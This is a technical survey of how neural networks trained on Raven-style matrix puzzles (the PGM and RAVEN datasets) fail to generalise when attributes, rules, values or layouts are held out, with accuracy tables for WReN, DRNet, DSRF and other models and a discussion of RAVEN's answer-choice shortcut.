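# Out-of-distribution generalisation in learned visual reasoners: which changes of attribute, rule or layout break them

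## How matrix puzzles are built and how a test can depart from training

Raven's Progressive Matrices are a non-verbal intelligence test that the psychologist John Raven introduced in 1936. Each puzzle is a 3×3 grid of simple drawings with the bottom-right one missing. The test-taker works out the pattern in the other eight drawings (the context panels) and picks the missing panel from a set of candidates, usually eight. Psychologists use the test widely because it needs almost no language and because scores on it correlate with scores on many other reasoning tests.

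Since the late 2010s, machine-learning researchers have also trained neural networks on large computer-generated collections of such puzzles, called Raven-style matrices. The best networks now answer nearly all of them correctly when the test puzzles come from the same generator with the same settings, which is called in-distribution testing. Their accuracy can drop sharply in out-of-distribution testing, where researchers deliberately make the test differ from training. Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026) note in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* that models close to perfect on familiar puzzles fall to near chance when the test uses values outside the trained range, or applies a rule to an attribute that training withheld. The interpretation of such a drop depends on how the puzzles are built.

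### Attributes, values and rules

The objects in a panel have attributes, such as size, colour or number. Each attribute takes a value, such as a particular grey level. A rule is a pattern that the values follow across a row. *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) describes almost every problem in the advanced version of Raven's test with five types of rule.

Most of the work with neural networks relies on two datasets, both of which adapt that list. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) introduced Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM) in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, and Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019) introduced the other dataset in *RAVEN*.

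| Rule | What it requires across a row | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | All three panels share one value, which may differ between rows | RAVEN |
| Progression | The value changes in one direction from panel to panel | Both |
| Arithmetic | The third value is the sum or difference of the first two | RAVEN |
| Distribute three, or consistent union | The same three values appear in every row, in any order | Both |
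| XOR, OR, AND | The third panel contains what exactly one, at least one, or both of the first two contain | PGM |

More than one rule can fit the same row. In an example from Carpenter and colleagues, an arrow points to twelve, four and eight o'clock. The row is a progression, because the arrow turns 120 degrees each time, but it is also a set of three values spread over the row. This complicates withholding progression from training, because a model could solve some of the withheld puzzles with a rule it has already learned.

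### Building and solving one puzzle

Barrett and colleagues generate a puzzle in four steps: choose the rules and the attributes they act on, choose values that obey those rules, choose values for everything else, and draw the panels. Suppose that the generator chooses progression for size and constant for colour. PGM has ten sizes and ten grey levels, so both can run from 1 to 10. The generator might then pick these values:

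| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | size 1, grey 4 | size 2, grey 4 | size 3, grey 4 |
| Row 2 | size 3, grey 2 | size 4, grey 2 | size 5, grey 2 |
| Row 3 | size 2, grey 5 | size 3, grey 5 | ? |

In this example, every panel holds a single square in the centre, and only its size and grey level vary. In the first row, the size increases by one from each panel to the next and the grey level stays at 4. The second row follows the same rules with different values. The third row begins with squares of sizes 2 and 3, both at grey level 5, so its last panel must hold a square of size 4 at the same grey level.

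A generator can make a puzzle harder by randomly varying the attributes that no rule governs, as long as they form no pattern of their own. Barrett and colleagues' best model scored 62.6% on test puzzles with these distractions and 78.3% on puzzles without them.

The puzzle still needs seven wrong candidates. *Automatic Generation of Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Wang and Su, 2015) sets two conditions for them. Exactly one candidate may satisfy all the rules, and a solver who misses any one rule must be left with more than one possible answer. Here, three wrong candidates could have the right grey and a wrong size, three could have the right size and a wrong grey, and one could have both wrong. A solver who notices only the colour rule then has four candidates to choose from.

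Many generators produce wrong candidates by changing one attribute of the right answer. Zhang and colleagues did this, and *TACIT Benchmark* (2026) still does. As a result, the right answer's values can be the most common among the candidates. In this small example, those values are size 4 and grey 5, so a solver could find the answer without looking at the grid. Such a regularity is called a shortcut, and RAVEN turned out to contain one. To detect shortcuts, researchers train a context-blind model, which receives only the candidates.

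### Two meanings of "rule"

Zhang and colleagues write each rule as an attribute paired with a pattern, and they count constant as a pattern. The worked puzzle therefore has three rules (progression of size, constant colour and constant shape). PGM has no constant rule, so under its scheme the same puzzle would have only one, progression of size. This difference in counting partly explains why Zhang and colleagues report an average of 6.29 rules per puzzle for RAVEN and 1.37 for PGM.

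The word "rule" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean an abstract pattern, such as progression, whatever attribute it applies to, or a rule–attribute pair, such as progression of size. Carpenter and colleagues distinguished the two as rule types and rule tokens, but later papers often do not. A claim that a model solved puzzles with "unseen rules" may mean that its training included no progression at all, or only that it included progression of number but not of size. Solving the puzzles is a much smaller achievement in the second case. It is clearer to use "rule" only for the abstract pattern.

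### How the test can differ from training

With a generator, a researcher can decide exactly what the training set contains and leaves out. A regime pairs training settings with test settings, and PGM defines eight regimes. The worked puzzle can illustrate the main shifts between training and test.

| Shift | Training puzzles | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| New values between familiar ones | Sizes 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 | Sizes 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 |
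| New values beyond familiar ones | Sizes 1 to 5 | Sizes 6 to 10 |
| Familiar rule on a new attribute | Progression of size and of number, never of colour | Progression of colour |
| New combination of familiar pairs | Progression of size in some puzzles and constant colour in others, never both | Progression of size with constant colour |
| Absent rule | No progression of anything | Progression of size |
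| Unseen objects | Squares and circles | Stars |
| New layout | One square in the centre | Two squares side by side, each with its own rules |

A "new attribute" in a test has usually appeared in training, but under different rules or none. In the PGM regime that holds out the colour of shapes, no training puzzle applies a rule to that colour, though it may still vary as a distraction. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2024), in *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh*, use a different scheme, in which the held-out attribute stays constant along every training row and follows some other rule in the test. If that attribute is colour, the model has seen many shades of grey in training, but it has also had good reason to treat a change of shade along a row as a sign of a wrong answer. PGM also has a milder version, in which training includes size under other rules and progression on other attributes, but never progression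 on size.

A test can also differ from training in layout. RAVEN has seven layouts, and Zhang and colleagues trained a model on one and tested it on another. Małkiński and Mańdziuk point out that the rules and attributes stay the same in such a test, so mostly the appearance changes. They designed their own regimes to shift the difficulty from perception towards reasoning.

A rule absent from training is in principle the hardest case, because the model has no trained rule to apply and must work out the pattern from the two complete rows. *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2025) examines this shift.

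### Why a random split is not enough

The standard way to test a trained model is to shuffle all the puzzles and set some aside. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 60% of RAVEN for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The model has never received the exact images in the test puzzles, but those puzzles use the same rules, attributes and values as the training puzzles.

When the test uses the same sizes as training, a network could in principle pass every PGM test puzzle on size progression by memorising the acceptable rows, without learning anything that corresponds to "increasing". Progression in PGM requires only that the values increase along the row, so ten sizes give 120 possible sequences of three. PGM has 1.2 million training puzzles and 29 possible combinations of rule, object and attribute, so each combination occurs in at least about 41,000 puzzles on average. If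 training uses only the five smallest sizes and the test only the five largest, training has ten possible sequences and none of them occurs in the test. The memorised rows are then no help, although the rule still applies.

We would expect a network to score highly on a random split whether or not it had memorised anything, so a high score does not show that it has.

Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, measured how a model's accuracy changes as the test rules depart from those in training. They used Sudoku-like number grids instead of matrices. Each grid obeyed a fixed base rule plus two to four extra rules from a pool of 49, and the model received a short symbolic description of the extra rules. It solved 99.2% of new puzzles under rule sets from training, and 98.5% under new combinations of trained rules. When the test combined rules from two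 groups that training had always kept apart, accuracy fell to 67.6%. For rules absent from training, accuracy depended on their components, such as whether a rule links rows or columns and by what offset. The model solved 79.0% of puzzles when every pair of the new rule's components had occurred together in some trained rule, and 34.6% when at least one pair had not. A model given no description solved 52.1% of the puzzles in this last group. The model receives the grids as symbols, so poor vision cannot explain any of the drop, and a random split would have measured only the 99.2%.

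### Chance level and the generalisation gap

With eight candidates, a model that guesses at random is right 12.5% of the time. PGM has 200,000 test puzzles per regime, so a random guesser would nearly always score within 0.2 percentage points of that. A score of 17% is therefore better than guessing, but it need not reflect much reasoning. In the worked puzzle, a solver who uses the colour rule but ignores size is right 25% of the time. Barrett and colleagues' context-blind model reached 22.4% on their ordinary split, so 22.4% is a better baseline than 12.5% for judging the other models.

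Validation puzzles are a second held-back set, which researchers use to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. In an out-of-distribution regime, the validation puzzles share the training distribution and only the test puzzles depart from it (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025, *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*). The generalisation gap is validation accuracy minus test accuracy. For Barrett and colleagues' best model, the gap was 0.4 percentage points on the ordinary split (63.0% against 62.6%) and 52.1 points when test values lay beyond the trained range (69.3% against 17.2%).

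The gap between validation and test accuracy can be misleading on its own. A model that guesses on both sets has no gap, and the gap can widen even as a model improves. In one PGM regime with new combinations of attributes, Barrett and colleagues raised test accuracy from 27.2% to 51.7% by also training the model to name the rules, but validation accuracy rose slightly more, so the gap grew from 19.5 to 21.7 points. They also warn that test sets in different regimes may differ in difficulty, so test accuracies are not comparable across regimes.

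### Perceiving, inferring and applying

Suppose a model trained on sizes 1 to 5 fails the worked puzzle with sizes 6 to 10. It may be unable to tell size 9 from size 10 because training never required it to, it may see the sizes correctly but not detect the progression, or it may detect the progression but choose the wrong candidate. All three failures produce the same wrong answer. Barrett and colleagues raise the first, perceptual explanation for their own result, since the rules in that regime were the same as in training.

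Perceiving these puzzles includes deciding which objects in different panels correspond. Carpenter and colleagues describe a solver who sees a shaded square in one panel, then a shaded triangle and an unshaded square in the next, and must decide which of the two corresponds to the first square. Results on RAVEN give some idea of how much of the difficulty lies in these early stages. Zhang and colleagues wrote a simple search program that received each puzzle as symbols and solved every one, while people solved 84% and the best network 60%. But the program also received the list of possible rules, so its perfect score does not show that perception alone held the networks back.

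Two recent studies of general-purpose models tried to separate the stages, and their results appear to disagree. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used puzzles in which a model must find a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. They read the models' written reasoning and traced about 80% of failures to perception. Accuracy also rose considerably when a model described each image separately before reasoning. *StemBind* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked three questions about each puzzle: what it shows, which rule governs it, and which candidate completes it. Even when models answered the first two correctly, they chose the wrong candidate 51.2% of the time.

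Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in counting. Wang and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so misreading the picture counts as a perceptual failure even if the model would also have misapplied the rule. The 51.2% figure excludes every puzzle on which the questions detected that a model had misread the picture. The puzzles differed too, and picking a rule from a list of options is easier than finding it unaided. Neither percentage applies to a network trained only on matrices. Such a network usually outputs only its choice of candidate, so there is no written reasoning to inspect, and its accuracy on a shifted test is not enough to identify which stage failed.

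## Procedurally Generated Matrices and their eight training and test splits

Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind built PGM, the first large collection of Raven-style matrices for testing deep neural networks, and researchers still use it to compare new models. Its eight regimes withhold different things from training, so comparing a model's scores across them helps narrow down what it has learned.

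### The 29 triples

The generator describes each puzzle with one to four triples of the form [rule, object, attribute], where the object is either the shapes or the lines in the panels. For example, [progression, shape, colour] means that the grey level of the shapes increases along the rows or columns.

| Object and attribute | Values | Possible rules | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape size | 10 sizes | All five | 5 |
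| Shape colour | 10 grey levels | All five | 5 |
| Shape type | Circle, triangle, square, pentagon, hexagon, octagon, star | All five | 5 |
| Shape number | 0 to 9 | Progression, consistent union | 2 |
| Shape position | Fixed places in the panel | XOR, OR, AND | 3 |
| Line colour | 10 grey levels | All five | 5 |
| Line type | Two diagonals, vertical, horizontal, diamond, circle | XOR, OR, AND, consistent union | 4 |

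Five rules and seven combinations of object and attribute would give 35 triples. Barrett and colleagues left out six that make little sense or cause conflicts, such as progression of line type. They also never put rules on number and position in the same puzzle, because a rule on the shapes' positions also determines their number.

### What each regime withholds

Each regime has 1.2 million training puzzles, 20,000 validation puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles.

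| Regime | Training puzzles | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Any triples | Any triples, in new puzzles |
| Interpolation | Every second value of colour and size | The values in between |
| Extrapolation | The lower half of the colour and size values | The upper half |
| Held-out attribute pairs | Rules on 16 of the 20 possible pairs of attributes | Rules on one of the other 4 pairs |
| Held-out triple pairs | 360 of the 400 possible pairs of triples | At least one of the other 40 pairs |
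| Held-out triples | 22 of the 29 triples | At least one of the other 7 |
| Held-out line-type | No rule on line type | At least one rule on line type |
| Held-out shape-colour | No rule on shape colour | At least one rule on shape colour |

In the interpolation and extrapolation regimes, every puzzle has at least one rule on colour or size, so a model has to handle unfamiliar values in every test puzzle.

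The two regimes with held-out pairs use only puzzles with at least two triples. In the triple-pair regime, training might exclude puzzles that combine progression of shape size with XOR of line colour, but it can still include puzzles that combine those two attributes under other rules. The attribute-pair regime removes more, so training might contain no puzzles with rules on both shape size and line colour, whatever the rules are. In both regimes, the model has been trained on each triple separately.

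The held-out triples regime removes that separate practice by withholding seven triples from training. These include one for each row of the first table, so training still has other rules on every attribute. The line-type and shape-colour regimes each withhold every triple for one attribute.

### The Wild Relation Network

Barrett and colleagues also designed a network for these puzzles, the Wild Relation Network (WReN). They named it after Mary Wild, who worked on the original matrices with her husband, John Raven.

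WReN scores the eight candidates one at a time. For candidate *k*, it takes the eight context panels and that candidate as a set of nine panels, *X*ₖ. A small convolutional network, which is a standard type of image-processing network, turns each panel into a vector. A tag on the vector records the panel's place in the grid. The score of the candidate is

*s*ₖ = *f* ( Σ *g*(*y*, *z*) ), where the sum runs over all panels *y* and *z* in *X*ₖ.

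Both *g* and *f* are small neural networks. *g* takes two panels and produces a vector that can describe how they relate. Nine panels give 81 ordered pairs, counting each panel paired with itself, and WReN adds up the 81 vectors. *f* then turns the total into a single score. A softmax function converts the eight candidates' scores into probabilities, and the model chooses the most probable candidate.

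This design assumes that the answer depends on comparisons between panels. But *g* never receives more than two panels at once. A rule such as XOR links three panels, so the network can only detect it by combining the pairwise results in *f*.

In the neutral regime, WReN reached 62.6% accuracy. ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, reached 42.0% when it received all 16 panels together. A version of ResNet that scored one candidate at a time, as WReN does, reached 48.0%. Scoring candidates separately therefore explains only part of WReN's advantage, and its pairwise comparisons probably explain much of the rest.

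### Accuracy by regime

The table gives WReN's accuracy in percent. The last column gives the test accuracy of a context-blind network, which Barrett and colleagues trained separately for each regime.

| Regime | WReN, validation | WReN, test | Gap | Context-blind, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0 | 62.6 | 0.4 | 22.4 |
| Interpolation | 79.0 | 64.4 | 14.6 | 18.4 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7 | 27.2 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
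| Held-out triple pairs | 63.9 | 41.9 | 22.0 | 15.0 |
| Held-out triples | 63.4 | 19.0 | 44.4 | 11.6 |
| Held-out line-type | 59.5 | 14.4 | 45.1 | 14.4 |
| Held-out shape-colour | 59.1 | 12.5 | 46.6 | 12.5 |
| Extrapolation | 69.3 | 17.2 | 52.1 | 14.1 |

WReN's accuracy fell by 15 to 22 percentage points when the test used attribute values between those seen in training or new combinations of familiar triples, and by 44 to 52 points in the last four regimes.

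Barrett and colleagues infer from the results on pairs that WReN had not simply memorised each combination of triples as a separate pattern. Its score of 41.9% on triple pairs supports this, since the context-blind network scored 15.0%. The score does not show that WReN usually worked out both triples in a pair, because recognising one can rule out some candidates.

WReN did much worse when the triple was new, choosing the right answer in only 19.0% of the held-out triples puzzles, even though its training had covered most of the rules and all of the attributes. It seems to have learned "progression of size" largely as one pattern, without a general notion of progression that it could apply to size. Familiar triples may have helped with some of the correct answers, because they can appear in the same puzzle as a withheld one.

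On the neutral regime, part of WReN's 62.6% could come from the same regularities in the candidates that gave the context-blind network its 22.4%. In the other regimes the context-blind network scored between 11.6% and 18.4%, presumably because the regularities it had learned in training were less useful on the shifted test. Such shortcuts are therefore unlikely to explain much of WReN's 41.9% on triple pairs. On line type and shape colour, however, WReN scored exactly the same as the context-blind network, so there is no sign that the grid helped it.

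Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing absolute scores across regimes, and the puzzles do vary a great deal in difficulty even when nothing is withheld from training. In the neutral regime, WReN solved 68.5% of puzzles with one triple and 51.1% of those with two. Among puzzles with one triple, it solved 78.3% of those about lines and 46.2% of those about shapes. Every test puzzle in the shape-colour regime has a rule on shapes, so that test would probably be harder than the line-type test even for a network trained on everything.

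The validation scores also vary, and they are high for interpolation and extrapolation partly because halving the number of colours and sizes makes the training task simpler. Training a second copy of the network on the neutral puzzles and running it on every regime's test set could separate difficulty from generalisation. Comparing models within the same regime also avoids the problem.

### Training the network to name the rules

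Barrett and colleagues then tried auxiliary rule supervision. During training, the network had to choose the answer and also fill in 12 yes-or-no labels describing the puzzle: two for the objects, five for the attributes and five for the rules. Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures the network's errors. In this experiment it was

total loss = answer loss + 10 × label loss.

For a puzzle with progression of shape size, the correct labels are "yes" for shape, size and progression, and "no" for everything else. If a puzzle has several triples, a label is "yes" when any of them contains that item. The labels therefore don't show which items belong to the same triple. For example, a puzzle with progression of shape size and XOR of shape colour has the same labels as one with XOR of shape size and progression of shape colour.

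Song and Yuan (2025), in *Johnny*, ran a similar experiment on a much stronger network. They gave it a learned vector for every possible rule description and trained it to match the patterns it extracted from the grid to the correct vectors. The table gives both networks' test accuracy (%) with and without labels in training.

| Regime | WReN | WReN with labels | Johnny | Johnny with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
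| Interpolation | 64.4 | 67.4 | 81.0 | 92.2 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 27.2 | 51.7 | 29.3 | 98.0 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 41.9 | 56.3 | 45.1 | 98.0 |
| Held-out triples | 19.0 | 20.1 | 23.1 | 28.5 |
| Held-out line-type | 14.4 | 16.4 | 26.2 | 27.0 |
| Held-out shape-colour | 12.5 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Extrapolation | 17.2 | 15.5 | 18.7 | 13.0 |

The labels helped both networks substantially with new combinations of familiar triples but made little difference with unfamiliar triples, and accuracy on extrapolation fell. The extra training itself worked, since the labels raised WReN's validation accuracy in the held-out triples regime from 63.4% to 80.0%, but its test accuracy there rose by only about one point.

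The difference suggests that labels make a network better at recognising the triples it was trained on, so it can still recognise them when two appear together for the first time. The labels do not seem to make it represent a rule separately from the attributes paired with that rule in training.

The form of the labels may be part of the reason. WReN's labels do not connect rules to attributes, so they do not directly train it to work out which rule governs which attribute. Song and Yuan acknowledge a different restriction in their method, which requires a complete list of the possible rule descriptions. Even a listed description provides no training signal if it never occurs in the training data.

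Barrett and colleagues also used the labels to examine WReN's errors. When the network predicted the rules correctly, it chose the right candidate 86.8% of the time, compared with 32.1% when it predicted them wrongly. The difference was smaller for attributes (79.5% against 49.0%). They infer that identifying the rule is the most critical step. But this is only a correlation, since an easy puzzle makes both the rule and the answer easier to get right. The same analysis on held-out triples would be more informative, because it could show whether WReN fails to identify a rule on a new attribute or identifies it but chooses the wrong candidate.

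### Results from later networks

Later networks came close to solving the neutral regime, but higher in-distribution accuracy did not by itself produce better generalisation. In *Dynamic Inference with Neural Interpreters*, Gondal, Rahaman and colleagues (2021) tested a vision transformer, a general-purpose image network that learns which parts of its input to relate to one another. On the held-out triples regime, it scored higher than WReN in validation (73.8% against 63.4%) but lower on the test (15.9% against 19.0%). They also built a network that sends information through reusable modules, hoping it would recombine them to solve new kinds of puzzle. This network reached 79.9% in validation and 20.0% on the test.

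Małkiński and Mańdziuk later compared seven networks across all eight regimes. Three of them hold most of the best scores:

- DRNet, by Zhao, Xu and Si (2024), in *Learning Visual Abstract Reasoning through Dual-Stream Networks*, processes every panel with two separate image encoders and merges the results.
- Slot-Abstractor, by Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024), in *Slot Abstractors*, divides each panel into objects and reasons from comparisons between them.
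- PoNG, Małkiński and Mańdziuk's own convolutional network, also trains on rule labels.

*DSRF* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) presents another network, which predicts the last panel of a row from the first two and analyses the difference between the prediction and the actual panel. Its strongest version also does this for columns. The table gives test accuracy in percent, using that version for DSRF.

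| Regime | WReN | DRNet | Slot-Abstractor | PoNG | DSRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 62.6 | 99.1 | 91.5 | 98.1 | 99.9 |
| Interpolation | 64.4 | 83.8 | 91.6 | 75.2 | 92.1 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 27.2 | 93.7 | 63.3 | 92.1 | 71.3 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 41.9 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 97.7 | 86.7 |
| Held-out triples | 19.0 | 48.8 | 20.4 | 46.1 | 37.3 |
| Held-out line-type | 14.4 | 27.9 | 16.7 | 16.9 | 19.9 |
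| Held-out shape-colour | 12.5 | 13.1 | 14.3 | 12.6 | 19.4 |
| Extrapolation | 17.2 | 22.2 | 39.3 | 19.9 | 40.2 |

The best networks now solve most puzzles that combine familiar triples in new ways. PoNG reached 97.7% on triple pairs with the help of rule labels. DRNet reached 93.7% on attribute pairs without them, so this kind of generalisation does not require labels.

Tests of DRNet, which combines a convolutional encoder with a vision transformer, show that encoder design can matter a lot. On held-out attribute pairs, DRNet scored 93.7% with both encoders, 72.3% with only the transformer and 62.9% with only the convolutional encoder. Two transformers did almost as well as the original (92.6%), but two convolutional encoders reached only 73.8%.

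The version with two convolutional encoders scored slightly higher than DRNet on in-distribution puzzles from a corrected version of RAVEN (98.2% against 97.6%), but 20 points lower on new attribute pairs. Choosing between the two designs by their RAVEN scores alone would therefore have favoured the one that was worse at this kind of generalisation.

Held-out triples are harder. DRNet solved 48.8% of these puzzles, compared with 99.1% of the neutral ones. Its score is still well above WReN's 19.0%, so a network can transfer some rules to attributes they were never paired with in training. Slot-Abstractor, which was designed to reason about relations rather than particular features, scored only 20.4%.

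Differences of a few points between networks may not mean much. Zhao et al. and Mondal et al. trained only one network for each regime, so these figures do not show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

The two regimes that withhold every rule on an attribute remain the least solved. All seven networks in Małkiński and Mańdziuk's comparison scored between 12.6% and 16.9% on shape colour. Li and colleagues raised the best score to 19.4%, still less than seven points above guessing. On line type, MRNet, a 2021 network that analyses panels at several scales, scored highest in the comparison at 30.1%, although newer networks beat it on most other regimes.

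Gondal and colleagues left both regimes out of their experiments, arguing that these mainly test how well a network extracts visual features, not whether it can recombine knowledge. There is a good case for this view, because when no training puzzle has a rule on shape colour, a network can discard colour in its first layers without doing worse in training. Training even favours discarding it when colour varies as a distraction. If the encoder has discarded colour, the reasoning part of the network cannot use it in the test.

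The result is still a failure to generalise. Barrett and colleagues argue that someone who can apply XOR to the colour of lines would almost certainly be able to apply it to the colour of shapes, though people might not know what it means to apply XOR to sizes. They gave no formal human baseline because they thought it misleading to compare unpractised people with networks trained on a controlled set of puzzles. In informal tests on neutral puzzles, people with a lot of experience of such tests could score above 80%, while newcomers often failed to answer all the questions.

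### Does extrapolation fail in perception?

WReN scored 64.4% on interpolation but only 17.2% on extrapolation. Barrett and colleagues suggested that the extrapolation score was low because the model may not perceive values outside the range it was trained on.

WReN's other results make this plausible. Even in the neutral regime, where it had trained on every size, it solved only 26.4% of puzzles with a single rule on shape size, compared with 80.1% when the rule was on shape number. Barrett and colleagues conclude that it struggled to tell similar sizes apart.

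DRNet solved 99.1% of the neutral puzzles but 22.2% of the extrapolation puzzles. It must distinguish familiar sizes and shades well to solve that many neutral puzzles, so poor vision in general cannot explain the later results. If perception is the cause, the problem must be specific to unfamiliar values.

Slot-Abstractor provides a partial test of this. Mondal and colleagues first trained its object encoder to reconstruct panels from the neutral training set, which contains the full range of colours and sizes. They then froze the encoder and trained only the reasoning part on the extrapolation puzzles. The encoder had already processed the values that the regime is supposed to withhold, which gives Slot-Abstractor an advantage over networks trained only on the restricted puzzles.

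The network scored 39.3%, about twice the score of most other networks. This fits the perceptual explanation, but the network also differs from the others in how it reasons. It still scored 52 points below its result on the neutral regime, so an encoder exposed to the full range was not enough to solve the problem.

Results from STSN, an earlier network also by Mondal, Webb and Cohen, suggest that the reasoning part matters. STSN uses the same kind of object encoder and pre-training but passes the objects to an ordinary transformer. It scored 98.2% on the neutral regime and only 20.4% on extrapolation. The comparison is imperfect because STSN's encoder kept changing during training on the puzzles and may have lost some of its ability to represent the withheld values.

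The results for DSRF are stronger evidence against a purely perceptual explanation. Li and colleagues compared a version that reasons only along rows with one that also reasons along columns, using the same type of image encoder in both. Adding column reasoning raised accuracy on extrapolation from 31.5% to 40.2% but made almost no difference on the neutral regime (99.8% against 99.9%). Changing how a model reasons can therefore improve its performance on unfamiliar values even when its in-distribution accuracy is already close to 100%.

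A network could also perceive a new value correctly but fail to compare it with others. In WReN, *g* trains only on vectors from panels with low values, so it may recognise an increase from size 2 to size 3 but not one from size 8 to size 9, even if the encoder represents all four sizes accurately. This explanation and the perceptual one fit the drop in extrapolation accuracy equally well when training includes rule labels, since better practice on low values need not help with high ones.

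Perception probably causes part of the failure, but the results for DSRF make it unlikely to be the only cause. One could test this directly by training two copies of the same network on the extrapolation puzzles with frozen encoders, one pre-trained on all values and the other only on the lower half. The difference between their test scores would show how much of the failure comes from not pre-training the encoder on high values.

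## RAVEN: biased answer choices and transfer between panel layouts

The PGM regimes change the rules, objects and values between training and test, but none of them holds out a layout. RAVEN, by Zhang and colleagues, makes such a test possible. It has 70,000 puzzles, 10,000 for each of its seven layouts. Many researchers have used it because training on it takes far less computing power than training on PGM.

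Zhang and colleagues generated RAVEN's wrong answers in a way that lets a network choose the right answer more than 90% of the time without seeing the grid. This makes many high scores on RAVEN, including those on new layouts, hard to interpret.

### The seven layouts

Four of the layouts divide each panel into two components, such as left and right halves, each with its own rules. The table gives the accuracy (%) of college students and of Zhang and colleagues' best network, which was trained on all seven layouts together.

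| Layout | What each panel holds | Components | People | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | One object in the middle | 1 | 95.5 | 58.1 |
| 2x2Grid | Objects in a 2×2 grid | 1 | 81.8 | 46.5 |
| 3x3Grid | Objects in a 3×3 grid | 1 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Left-Right | One object on each side | 2 | 86.4 | 65.8 |
| Up-Down | One object above another | 2 | 81.8 | 67.1 |
| Out-InCenter | One object inside another | 2 | 86.4 | 69.1 |
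| Out-InGrid | A 2×2 grid inside an object | 2 | 81.8 | 60.1 |

The rules act on five attributes: number, position, shape, size and colour. Rotation can also vary, but only as a distraction. RAVEN's 440,000 rule labels work out at four per component, which fits one rule each for shape, size and colour and one for number or position. When a component always holds a single object, the number-or-position rule is trivially constant. Three layouts have one component and four have two, so the average is (3 × 4 + 4 × 8) / 7 ≈ 6.29 rules per puzzle.

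With this many rules, simple rule labels are less useful than on PGM. When Zhang and colleagues trained their best network to also name the rules, using yes-or-no labels like those of Barrett and colleagues, its accuracy fell from 59.6% to 20.7%. In a puzzle with eight rules, most of these labels are probably "yes", and they don't show which component a rule belongs to. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022), in *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, report that a more precise encoding of the rules overcomes this problem.

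People did best on Center, the simplest layout, but the network did better on all four two-component layouts than on Center. Zhang and colleagues called this counter-intuitive, but their method for generating the wrong answer choices may explain it.

### How the wrong answers reveal the right one

Each wrong answer in RAVEN is a copy of the right one with one rule-governed attribute changed. Zhang and colleagues changed only one attribute per answer to save computation and make the wrong answers harder to tell from the right one.

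In the worked puzzle from the first section, the right answer is a square of size 4 at grey level 5. The method could produce these candidates:

| Candidate | Shape | Size | Grey level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | Square | 4 | 5 |
| B | Square | 1 | 5 |
| C | Square | 3 | 5 |
| D | Square | 6 | 5 |
| E | Square | 4 | 2 |
| F | Square | 4 | 8 |
| G | Circle | 4 | 5 |
| H | Triangle | 4 | 5 |

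Six of the eight candidates are squares, five have size 4, and six have grey level 5. Only candidate A has the most common value of every attribute, so a solver can find the answer by majority vote on each attribute, without seeing the grid.

The vote almost always works. If *k* of the seven wrong candidates change the size, the right size appears 8 − *k* times. Each wrong size appears only once, because two candidates with the same wrong size would be identical. The right size therefore wins unless all seven change it, and the same applies to the other attributes.

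These candidates also satisfy Wang and Su's two conditions for wrong answers. But those conditions assume that the solver uses the grid, so they can't rule out a shortcut that ignores it.

*A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* describes the flaw differently, reporting that RAVEN's wrong answer choices often break several rules at once. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' description of their method.

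### Which networks used the shortcut

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021) identified the flaw in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*. According to the survey by Małkiński and Mańdziuk, they trained context-blind versions of two networks on RAVEN, which saw the answer choices but not the question. A ResNet reached 71.9%, above the 59.6% that Zhang and colleagues' best network had scored with the whole puzzle. CoPINet, a later network from Zhang's group, reached 94.2%, above the human score of 84.4%.

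Wu, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *The Scattering Compositional Learner*, obtained a similar result when they blanked out the context panels. CoPINet scored 91.4% with the context and 95.0% without it. Their own network, SCL, scored 91.6% with the context and 12.2% without it, which is about chance.

CoPINet compares each candidate with the others, which makes it easy to learn which one has the most in common with the rest. SCL instead puts one candidate at a time into the grid and scores each completed grid separately. Odouard and Mitchell (2022) point out in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* that a network that never compares candidates can't use the majority vote.

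DCNet, a network by Zhuo and Kankanhalli (2022), in *Effective Abstract Reasoning with Dual-Contrast Network*, also compares candidates. It computes a vector *g*ⱼ for the row and column that candidate *j* completes, and then subtracts a transformed average over all eight candidates:

*h*ⱼ = *g*ⱼ − φ( (*g*₁ + … + *g*₈) / 8 ), where φ is a small trained network.

On RAVEN, the right candidate shares more values with the others than any wrong candidate does, so its vector will tend to lie close to the average. The subtraction could therefore help DCNet find it. Removing this step cut DCNet's accuracy from 93.6% to 36.5% on RAVEN, but only from 68.6% to 57.8% on PGM. Zhuo and Kankanhalli suggest that the step matters more on RAVEN because its wrong answers are so similar to the right one, but the shortcut explains the difference at least as well.

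Results on I-RAVEN, a corrected version of the dataset, also suggest that DCNet relied on the shortcut. *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* reports that DCNet, trained on I-RAVEN puzzles without the progression rule, scored only 56.9% on new puzzles with the remaining rules.

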